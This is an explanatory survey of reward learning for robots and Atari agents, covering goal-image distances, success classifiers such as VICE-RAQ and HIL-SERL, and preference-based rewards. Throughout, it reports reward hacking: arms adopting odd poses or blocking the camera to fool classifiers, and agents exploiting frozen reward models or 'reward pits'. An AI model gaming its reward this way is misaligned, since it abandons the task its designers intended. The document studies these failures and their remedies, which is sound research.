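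The training imagines a reward of −1 for every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal. The value of a frame is then minus the number of frames still to come, with distant ones discounted. VIP doesn't learn this value with a separate network. It defines the value as minus the distance between the features φ of the frame o and those of the goal g:

V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖₂

Ideally, each frame's distance to the goal is 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9, the last three frames before the goal would be at distances 2.71, 1.9 and 1. The loss pulls the first and last frames of a clip together and penalises violations of this rule in between. The loss doesn't use actions, so ordinary video is enough.

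Ma and colleagues then used the decrease in distance to a goal image as the reward in a simulated kitchen, with 12 tasks seen from three camera positions. The simulator predicted the outcome of each candidate, so the result depended only on the reward. In the easier setting, where the arm started near the object, VIP solved about 30% of the tasks. A larger search raised this to 44%, but with features from other pretrained encoders, results often got worse as the search grew. Distances computed from those features had many low points unrelated to the task, and a larger search found more of them, which is a form of reward hacking that involves no training.

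VIP also helped a real robot arm learn by imitation from about 20 demonstrations per task, by giving more weight to moments that reduced the distance to the goal image. Compared with plain behaviour cloning on the same features, success rose from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel, over 10 attempts each.

VIP's distance reflects the pace of people in videos, who may pause or do something else on the way. In 2026, several groups instead fitted a distance to recordings from the environment in which the agent would plan. In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) first explain why ordinary distance is a poor guide to the number of steps left when the goal is far away. The average squared distance between a state and a goal k steps later depends on how much each varies and how closely they vary together. When k is large, how closely they vary together hardly changes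 with k, so states 20 and 21 steps away have about the same average distance to the goal.

They left the encoder and predictor as they were and added a small network that computes a new distance d. Training takes three states from one recording, an earlier one, a near one that follows it and a far one that follows later, and minimises

max(0, m + d(earlier, near) − d(earlier, far)).

The loss is zero once the far state is at least a margin m further away than the near one. Replacing the planner's distance with d raised average success on four simulated tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. But the new distance did not remove the problem of detours. When the planner applied it to every predicted state and not only to the final ones, success at moving a cube with a robot arm dropped to 4%, probably because that version penalised approaching the cube and preparing to grasp it. The distance is also symmetric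 by construction, while the number of steps is not, since knocking a cup off a table takes one movement and putting it back takes many.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) changes the encoder instead, so that recordings follow straighter paths through feature space. Its maps of several mazes show that distance in that space then tracks the minimum number of steps to the target, taking walls into account. By October 2026 there were enough such proposals that *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) sorted them into groups, including reachability predictions, value functions and curved feature spaces.

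### One photograph and larger models

*RoboJEPA*, which Meta published in October 2026, returns to the plain distance between features but drops the subgoals. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained its predictors, which have 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. (They put V-JEPA 2-AC's training data at about 26 hours, which matches one four-second clip from each of its 23,000 recordings.) The planner receives one photograph of the final state. It plans five steps ahead, carries out two movements and plans again. A search spread over many graphics cards takes several seconds even with the largest model.

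RoboJEPA addresses the error that builds up over long predictions. In one simulated kitchen task, a coffee machine blocked the straight path from the gripper to its goal. Larger models did not do reliably better on this task when trained on two-step predictions, but they did when the last phase of training used ten-step predictions. Even then, models with fewer than 300 million parameters got stuck on the near side of the machine, while larger ones went around it. In another task, the robot had to push a bag of flour. The goal photograph showed the robot in its starting pose, so only the bag's position differed. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations moved the bag toward its target.

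On a real Franka arm, the success rates were as follows. The last row shows π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions.

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | One photograph | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | One photograph | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | One photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Sentence | 5% | 0% | 53% |

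Grasping and lifting clearly improve with size, but pick-and-place levels off at around 30%. V-JEPA 2-AC did better with its three photographs, which suggests that the subgoals accounted for much of its success, although the objects and test conditions differed. Making the single photograph also took some effort, since the researchers moved the arm through a programmed motion and put the object into the gripper by hand.

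Zholus and colleagues report that a model's prediction error is a good guide to how well it will plan, which would greatly reduce the need for testing on robots. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using a smaller model, for which choosing the version with the lowest prediction error selected against the property that planning depends on. Both can be right, because RoboJEPA keeps its encoder fixed, so all its models share one set of features and differ only in how well they predict them. When training also changes the encoder, prediction error can fall because the features have become easier to predict, though they may also have become less useful.

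### When the features leave out the object

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. The paper introduces SLIM, a simulated pushing task with several small objects and a small round pusher. LeWorldModel, a compact model that trains its encoder and predictor together, succeeds in 98% of trials on PushT but succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM.

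Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the picture changed per step on SLIM and 0.64% on PushT. Most of the difference came from the objects, which the pusher rarely hit. An encoder that ignores the pusher and all the objects therefore makes only small prediction errors. The researchers found that they could not recover the position of the pusher or the objects from the features. Every candidate action led to nearly the same predicted features, so the planner had no basis for choosing one over another.

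Their remedy was an extra training task, inverse dynamics, in which a small network predicts the action taken between two successive frames from their features. This works only if the encoder's features record what the action changed. Average success rose from 0.3% to 35%, and the gain vanished when the researchers shuffled the actions during training. Most of the successes were in the easiest tier, where the pusher only has to move itself to a coloured zone. The success rate on the hard pushing tier was 16%. Giving the planner a series of goal images for the stages of the push, instead of one final image, raised that rate to 55%.

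Recovering the action still doesn't guarantee that the features record where everything is. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a second training task, where a network reproduces the measured physical state, such as positions and velocities, from two successive sets of features. The method was tested on four simulated tasks with goals 25 steps away.

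| Training | Two rooms | Reaching | PushT | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 94% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and physical state | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

Their results are also evidence against using straightness as a general measure of good features. On the cube task, recordings traced the straightest paths in LeWorldModel's feature space, yet its planner did worst, apparently because its features changed along only a few directions. The method requires someone to measure the physical state while collecting the training data. This is easy in a simulator, but a real cabinet would again need a sensor on the drawer during training recordings. At run time, the planner needs only the camera image and the goal photograph.

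## Success photographs and yes-or-no questions: VICE-RAQ

A system can train a classifier on many photographs of successes and failures, instead of matching one goal photograph as V-JEPA 2-AC does. The reward is then the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image shows success.

### A classifier as the reward

The person collects images s and labels each one y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure. A network learns to predict the label, and reinforcement learning trains the policy with the reward

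r(s) = log p(y = 1 | s).

Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward gives the agent credit for early progress. Suppose a classifier for the drawer task gives a probability of 0.001 when the gripper is far from the cabinet, 0.1 when it holds the middle handle and 0.99 when the drawer is open. The rewards are −6.9, −2.3 and −0.01, so reaching the handle raises the reward twice as much as then opening the drawer. This only works if the probability rises gradually, but neural networks tend to jump from one label to the other. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained the classifier on blends of two images, so that a blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7.

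The weak point is the collection of failure images, since the policy can hack the reward with images unlike any in the collection. If the classifier wrongly accepts one unusual image in a thousand, a robot that sees 20,000 such images during practice will encounter about 20 that are wrongly accepted. That error rate would seem tiny in a random sample, but training makes those 20 images more frequent.

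*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. It moved its arm into a peculiar position instead, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports similar behaviour in simulation with reward models trained on scored images. One arm was supposed to lift an object, but its reward stayed high after it dropped the object because the gripper was out of the camera's view. Another arm was supposed to stack two cubes but learned to block the camera's view of all the objects.

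To prevent this, the person would need examples of failure from every part of the space the robot might visit, including arm positions nobody would think to photograph.

### VICE: the policy supplies the failures

Variational inverse control with events, or VICE, gets its failures from the policy. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, begin with success examples only, plus a policy and a classifier that both start untrained. Training then repeats three steps:

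1. The policy acts, and the system stores what it sees and does.
2. The classifier learns to tell the success examples from the policy's own data, all of which it treats as failures.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise the reward that the new classifier gives.

If the policy finds a strange arm position that earns a high reward, many images of that position enter the failure set in the next round. The classifier learns to reject them, so the policy has to find another way to earn reward.

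The classifier has a special form. A network outputs a score f(s, a) for a situation and an action, and the probability that the pair came from the success examples is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy would choose that action. The reward is

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The first term is the learned score. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early. If exp(f) is 0.3 and the policy chooses the action with probability 0.1, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If that probability rises to 0.3, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.

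In theory, training converges when the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's data from the success examples, so D is 0.5 everywhere. An ordinary classifier would then give every image the same reward. In VICE, D = 0.5 only means that exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f can still vary between situations. Fu and colleagues identify f at this point with the log-probability that the desired event has happened. They call the connection approximate because it ignores how the policy changes the mix of situations the robot visits. Training also never fully converges if the robot starts every attempt with a closed drawer, because the classifier can always recognise the opening frames as failures.

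The classifier's probabilities can be combined into an objective in different ways. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 at each of three steps. If the event must happen at every step, the attempt scores 0.5³ = 0.125, and if it must happen at least once, the attempt scores 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Fu and colleagues compared the two objectives on a simulated running robot with hand-written probabilities. At its closest, the robot was 0.97 from its target under the at-least-once objective and 2.01 under the every-step objective, which penalises every step spent away from the target. With learned probabilities, the choice of objective made little difference.

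The main comparison was with a classifier trained once, in advance, with failure examples from a random policy. In a simulated task where an arm pushed a cylinder, the cylinder ended an average of 0.25 from its goal with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. With an error-free reward of 1 for having the cylinder in the goal region, the distance was 0.17. That reward gives no guidance until the cylinder first reaches the region, whereas VICE's score can rise along the way.

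This task needed 10,000 success examples, each with an action as well as an image. VICE also learned only from fresh experience, which in practice meant millions of steps. That is feasible in a simulator but not on a robot that takes about one step per second.

### Asking about the most convincing image

Singh and colleagues made three changes to run VICE on a real robot arm, and called the new method VICE-RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries. First, they used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores all past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The classifier takes its failure examples from the same stored experience. Second, they removed the need for actions in the success examples. When the formula for D needs an action for a photograph, the system samples one from the current policy, so the person only has to supply photographs.

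The third change was to have the system ask the person, at fixed intervals, whether the image with the highest score f since the last question shows success. Active learning systems more commonly ask about the image the classifier is least sure of, but the researchers found that this worked poorly. They wanted to catch false successes, which can only be images the classifier accepts.

If the answer is yes, the image is added to the success photographs. If it is no, nothing changes, because the image is already among the failures. The questions in VICE-RAQ therefore add successes that look different from the original photographs, such as a drawer opened from an unusual angle, while the policy's own data directly correct false successes. Asking about the highest-scoring image helps find these new successes, because that image is the most likely to be a real one.

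The researchers also tested the questions without VICE. In this version, called RAQ, the classifier trains on the images the person labels, whether the answer is yes or no, but it learns nothing from the thousands of images the person never sees.

### Three tasks on a real arm

A Sawyer arm learned each task from camera images alone. The percentages are success rates over 10 trials.

| | Mug onto a coaster | Cloth over a box | Book into a shelf |
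|---|---|---|---|
| Success photographs | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Practice time | about 90 minutes | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RAQ (questions only) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE (policy's failures only) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed every time, so some correction during training was necessary. Which kind matters more is less clear. Questions alone did better with the mug and VICE alone with the book, but both methods varied a lot between repeated runs in simulation, so part of the difference on the real robot may be luck. There is stronger evidence for combining them. In simulation, VICE-RAQ opened a cabinet door almost every time in all five runs, while VICE and RAQ each succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

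The cloth-draping task shows why the reward has to depend on the image. The researchers also trained a policy with a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper to the right position. That policy moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the box uncovered, because draping the cloth requires a curved path.

On the bookshelf, the robot usually chose the empty slot nearest to where its arm started, though nobody had asked it to. The reward accumulates at every step, so the robot earns more by reaching a successful state sooner.

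### Successes that count as failures

VICE labels every image from the policy as a failure, which is nearly correct at the start of training but becomes less so as the policy improves. The person can correct only a few of these labels. They answered 75 questions for 19,000 images, so most images of books the robot had shelved correctly stayed in the failure set. The published algorithm also leaves confirmed successes in that set, but this has little effect. If training draws equally from about 100 success images and 19,000 stored ones, it uses a confirmed image as a success about 190 times as often as it uses it as a failure.

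A simple calculation suggests that the wrong labels should be harmless. Suppose an ordinary classifier, without the π term, is trained on equal numbers of success photographs and stored images, and let q be the share of stored images that show success. The ideal output for a success is then 1/(1 + q), which is 0.95 when q is 5% and 0.67 when q is 50%. The ideal output for a failure is 0, because failures never appear among the photographs. Wrong labels therefore shrink the reward for success, but it would still be higher than the reward for failure.

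Real classifiers are not ideal, however, and can easily memorise 80 photographs. Once the robot's successes look like the photographs in every relevant way, the classifier can reduce its training error only by using irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the photographs, and it then rejects new successes. Xu and Denil observed this in a related method that also alternates between training a classifier and training a policy, but starts from whole demonstrations. In a simulated lifting task, the classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but rejected more and more of the equally successful demonstrations held out of training.

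They proposed treating the policy's data as unlabelled instead. If a share η of those images show success, the classifier's loss on the true failures can be estimated without knowing which ones they are:

loss on failures = loss on all the policy's images − η × loss on the success examples,

where each loss on the right is computed as if the images were failures. The subtraction cancels the penalty for accepting the policy's real successes. In the lifting task, the corrected classifier accepted the held-out demonstrations throughout training, and the policy became nearly as good as the expert.

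The method needs a value for η, though. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while low values made the classifier reject everything and high values made it accept everything. Xu and Denil kept η fixed during training, even though its true value rises as the policy improves.

The VICE-RAQ runs were short, so successes probably made up a small part of the stored data for most of training. The problem would be worse for a robot that kept learning for weeks under the same rule.

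### A fixed classifier and a human operator: HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a later system that returned to a classifier trained in advance and got much better results by having a person help with the actions. To collect training images for each task, an operator steers the robot and presses a button when the task is complete. About five minutes of this yields roughly 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, and the operator may add examples that the classifier gets wrong. The finished classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images and gives a reward of 1 for completion and 0 otherwise.

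The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise. When the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse for a few steps, then returns control. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the robot's practice. The algorithm learns the value of the human actions from the reward and doesn't have to copy them.

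Some of the results appear below. The imitation policies for the first four tasks had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human correction, but they learned by copying the human actions, without a reward. The Jenga imitation policy learned from 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
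| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 100 trials. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation, because later rewards count for less. When installing a solid-state drive, for example, the robot makes ten decisions per second, and each one reduces the value of the final reward by 3%. Success after 3.3 seconds is therefore worth 0.37 at the start, compared with 0.13 for success after 6.7 seconds.

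The same kind of fixed classifier had failed on all three of Singh and colleagues' tasks. Human help probably explains much of the difference, since demonstrations and corrections keep the robot near situations that the classifier has seen. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both, HIL-SERL never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 48% on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. The conditions also favoured the classifier, because the researchers cropped the images to the relevant area, changed the starting positions by only a few centimetres and did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings. For Jenga, a person rather than a classifier labelled the outcome of every attempt.

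### Less human work, and more weight on the classifier

HIL-SERL became a common baseline, and several groups have tried to reduce the work it requires. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of the intervention. On five real tasks, it raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human corrections with automatic ones based on a single demonstration. It needed no more training time than HIL-SERL to reach 100% on five of six tasks.

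Other groups start from a policy that can already do part of the task. *EXPO-FT* (2026) points out that HIL-SERL trains each policy from scratch and so cannot use what a large pretrained robot model has learned. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) keeps such a model and learns only small corrections to its actions, which raised success above 90% within 40 to 90 minutes. Human help cut emergency stops during an hour of training from 15 to 2. *Res-HIL* (2026) also learns corrections to an existing policy, and reached between 88% and 100% success on five tasks where HIL-SERL scored 100%, 94%, 84%, 0% and 0%. Rival groups ran these comparisons with their own tasks and time limits, so the results show that HIL-SERL does not always reach 100%, but not how well its developers could have made it perform.

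HIL-SERL's 84% also depends on what counts as success. The task was to insert a lid through an opening in a prescribed sequence, but HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through. Counting those trials as successes would raise its score to 100%. A classifier given only the final image may be unable to tell whether the robot followed the prescribed sequence or pushed the lid straight through.

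Even a small error rate can matter when the classifier judges every frame. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of failure images and an attempt lasts 100 steps. If the errors were independent, 63% of failed attempts would receive at least one false reward. *PAKT* (2026) pays the reward only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 0.95 on two consecutive frames, which would cut the 63% to about 1%. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier that misjudges one often misjudges the next.

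Overall accuracy can also hide whether a classifier's errors are mostly missed successes or accepted failures. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses a success classifier to reward attempts inside a learned video simulator. The classifier was correct on 468 of 500 test recordings, or 93.6%. It missed only 8 of the 276 successes but accepted 24 of the 224 failures, about one in nine, and a policy can learn to exploit errors of this second kind.

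A fixed classifier can also become outdated. In EvoHIL, the operator confirms successes during training, and the system uses these confirmations to update the classifier. In a task where a small arm pushed candy, the scene changed twice. At the end, the updated classifier agreed with the human labels about 96% of the time and the original one about 46%, where guessing would give 50%. The system never counts the classifier's own output as evidence of success, which prevents its errors from being reinforced.

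As in VICE-RAQ, though, every image without a confirmation counts as a failure, including successes that the operator missed or confirmed late. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it in exchange for fewer false rewards. The bias also affects the 96% figure, which measures agreement with the operator's confirmations rather than with what happened to the candy. *Robometer* (2026) uses the success output of a general reward model instead of training a classifier for each task.

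## Comparing clips and copying an expert: Atari without the score

A success classifier suits tasks that end in a recognisable state, such as a book on a shelf. In the racing game Enduro, where the player has to pass as many cars as possible, a single frame looks much the same whether the player is driving well or badly. But people can watch two short clips and say which shows better driving. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues turned such comparisons into a reward for deep reinforcement learning, and most later work uses their formula.

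Their method runs three processes at the same time. The agent plays and learns to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. The system picks pairs of clips from recent play and shows them to a person. The reward model trains on all the answers so far. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight benchmark tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Another 900 answers, which took less than an hour, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 answers each. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In Enduro, an agent trained on human labels beat one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling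 at the US minimum wage.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of an expert player to the clip comparisons. These demonstrations help with two problems: an untrained agent does so little of interest that comparing its clips provides almost no information, and even good comparisons provide only a few hundred bits per hour.

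### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model r̂ receives the last four frames as small grey images and outputs one number. The researchers blacked out the score display, so the model could not simply read it. A clip σ lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(o) over σ¹) / [exp(Σ r̂(o) over σ¹) + exp(Σ r̂(o) over σ²)].

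If the rewards add up to 1.2 in the first clip and 0.2 in the second, the formula gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate scores from pairwise judgments. Chess ratings use a similar idea.

Training minimises

loss = −Σ [μ(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹)],

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The label μ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, in which case training lowers the first sum and raises the second.

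People also press the wrong key sometimes, so the loss treats 10% of answers as random by replacing P with 0.9P + 0.05. When two sums differ by 10, a wrong key press then adds 3 to the loss instead of 10, so one mistake affects the model much less.

The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding the same amount to every frame's reward changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether an uneventful frame should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. With the perceptual reward functions described earlier, the agent earned reward just for staying alive, because the reward was always positive. Here the agent received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, so play became one endless episode in which a constant bonus makes no difference. The size of rewards is also hard to learn. A person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same label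 as one who prefers 11 points to 10, and the model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that involve the values in between.

### The training protocol

1. An expert game tester plays each game for three to nine episodes.
2. The policy trains on these recordings for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random values, so the policy learns mainly by copying.
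3. The policy plays, and the annotator compares 500 random pairs of clips from its play.
4. In some experiments, the system also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip of the expert and automatically labels the expert's clip as better.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels.
6. The policy trains on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches. The reward model can now score each recorded frame, so the policy also learns how much reward the expert's moves lead to.
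7. The main loop runs 500 times. The agent plays 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the annotator compares new pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on the enlarged collection.

The first round of pretraining is necessary so that the annotator has reasonable play to compare. The second is necessary because part of the policy's loss is calculated from rewards, which were not available during the first round.

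The full schedule has 6,800 labels, and shorter ones have 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Labelling slows as training goes on. Even the full set covers at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%. Labelling it takes about nine hours at 750 labels per hour, while the agent's play would last more than 900 hours at normal speed. In most runs, a program supplied the labels by comparing the clips' true game scores. This allowed Ibarz and colleagues to run many experiments and to separate the method's errors from people's errors. In a smaller set of runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the labels.

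### Holding the expert's action above the others

The policy is a network that estimates an action value Q(o, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a on seeing observation o. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. It learns with an algorithm from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017).

A recording shows the result of only one of the 18 possible joystick actions at each step, not what the other 17 would have led to. Ordinary Q-learning makes this problem worse because it sets the value of an action to the reward received plus the highest value it estimates for any action at the next step. If the network overestimates an action that the expert never tried, the error spreads to all the steps before it.

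The remedy is an extra term in the loss:

J_E(Q) = max over a of [Q(o, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(o, a_E).

Here a_E is the expert's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0 and the best alternative, moving left, a value of 1.6. The largest term in the brackets is 1.6 + 1 = 2.6, so the loss is 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6. Training then raises the value of jumping and lowers that of moving left. The loss is zero when the value of every alternative is at least 1 below that of the expert's action.

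This term alone would teach the agent to copy the expert, but the agent's value estimates would be inconsistent from one step to the next, and it could not improve them from its own play. The full loss therefore also includes the Q-learning term and a penalty on large network weights. The margin term applies only to the expert's frames, but it stays in the loss throughout training. It therefore keeps pushing the agent towards the expert's action in those situations, even when a different action would earn more of the learned reward.

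### Results on nine games

The table gives average scores. The agents that learned from preferences had 6,800 labels from the simulated annotator.

| Game | Expert | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
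| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most comparisons between clips from an agent early in training are ties, a problem Singh and colleagues later pointed out. Demonstrations helped the agent reach parts of the game where comparisons are informative, and even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped a great deal. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels beat an agent without demonstrations that had six times as many labels.

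Agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences did better than pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, adding preferences made the agent much worse unless the automatic labels were included. With those labels, it did better than an agent that had the true score.

Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but the expert the agent had to beat was weak at both games, losing at Pong by an average of eight points. Agents also outscored the expert in Breakout, though their scores varied widely between runs and Ibarz and colleagues don't count the game as superhuman. In most of the other games, the agent scored far below the expert. The gap was largest in Seaquest, where it got less than a hundredth of the expert's score.

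In that game, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to surface. Because the end of a game carried only a small penalty, the agent gained more by staying down and shooting. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more than shooting an enemy, but the comparison labels did not capture how much more.

### When the expert or the annotator misleads

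Demonstrations made the Enduro agent worse because the margin term made it imitate a mediocre driver. Phasing that term out during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Automatic labels that always ranked the expert's clips above the agent's lowered the agent's score in Breakout for a similar reason. The best way to play Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, which the expert never did.

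Human annotators did about as well as the simulated one in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. There was only one human-labelled run for each reward model, so small differences mean little. Still, the reward models offer clues to what went wrong in these three games. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The instructions may have contributed, since the guide Christiano and colleagues wrote for Breakout began with hitting the ball.

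In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. Annotators also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. Adding errors at that rate to the simulated labels hardly affected performance in most games but reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge, presumably because so few of that game's labels carry any information.

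### Freezing the reward model

The 2017 experiments had already shown that labels collected only at the start of training are not enough. In Pong, an agent trained on such labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the same rally going forever. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the reward model, like a fixed success classifier, can overrate unfamiliar situations.

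Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from their most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward from its first step, which should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking.

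The researchers blame rewards that the model places at slightly the wrong moment. As an invented example, suppose picking up a key is worth 1, and the clips that show the pickup also show the character walking up to the key. Each label covers a whole clip, so a model that gives 0.5 for the approach and 0.5 for the pickup fits the labels as well as one that gives 1 for the pickup alone. An agent that walks up to the key and picks it up earns 1 from either model, but under the first model, an agent that walks up to the key and backs away ten times earns 5.

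In normal training, the annotator soon sees clips of this shuffling. They prefer a clip with a pickup, or see no difference between shuffling and standing still, and the reward for the approach falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the problem persisted only when the reward model was frozen. This correction depends on the annotator recognising the exploit. Their simulated annotator had access to the true score, but a person sees only the picture and can be fooled, as people were when a simulated hand only seemed to grasp its object.

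*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied why the frozen models failed to train new agents even though they had produced good ones. The experiment used a simulated running robot and simulated labels, and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling. Longer training improved the original agent, but new agents trained on its reward model did worse. A skilled agent supplies clips of skilled running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

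In a second test, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The reward model had seen little of the other room and sometimes gave it a high reward by accident. Averaging five reward models removed most of these errors, and new agents then did at least as well as the original. The original agent's performance hardly changed, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the benefit. Both environments are very simple, and the researchers don't claim that Atari failures have the same cause. Still, the results suggest that a reward model trained alongside one agent is best treated as a training aid for that agent, because it may not describe the goal well enough to be used for another.

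A more recent method repairs the reward deliberately. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a flawed reward that a person has written. The person then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and a network learns a correction to add to the written reward. When the written reward ranks a pair of attempts wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one. In the example of the key, this means removing the reward for shuffling. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

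### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be more useful than the simulated annotator in games where points are rare, because people can encourage promising exploration before any points arrive. The labels show that annotators tried to do this by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This led to what the paper calls "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something pointless.

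Suppose the agent should leave a room by a door on the right. The annotator prefers clips in which it moves right, and the reward model learns to assign high reward to being near the door. The agent can then collect reward by walking around near the door for the rest of the game. Each answer was sensible at the time, but the annotator meant only that the agent was doing better than before, and the reward model gives reward for every visit to the door.

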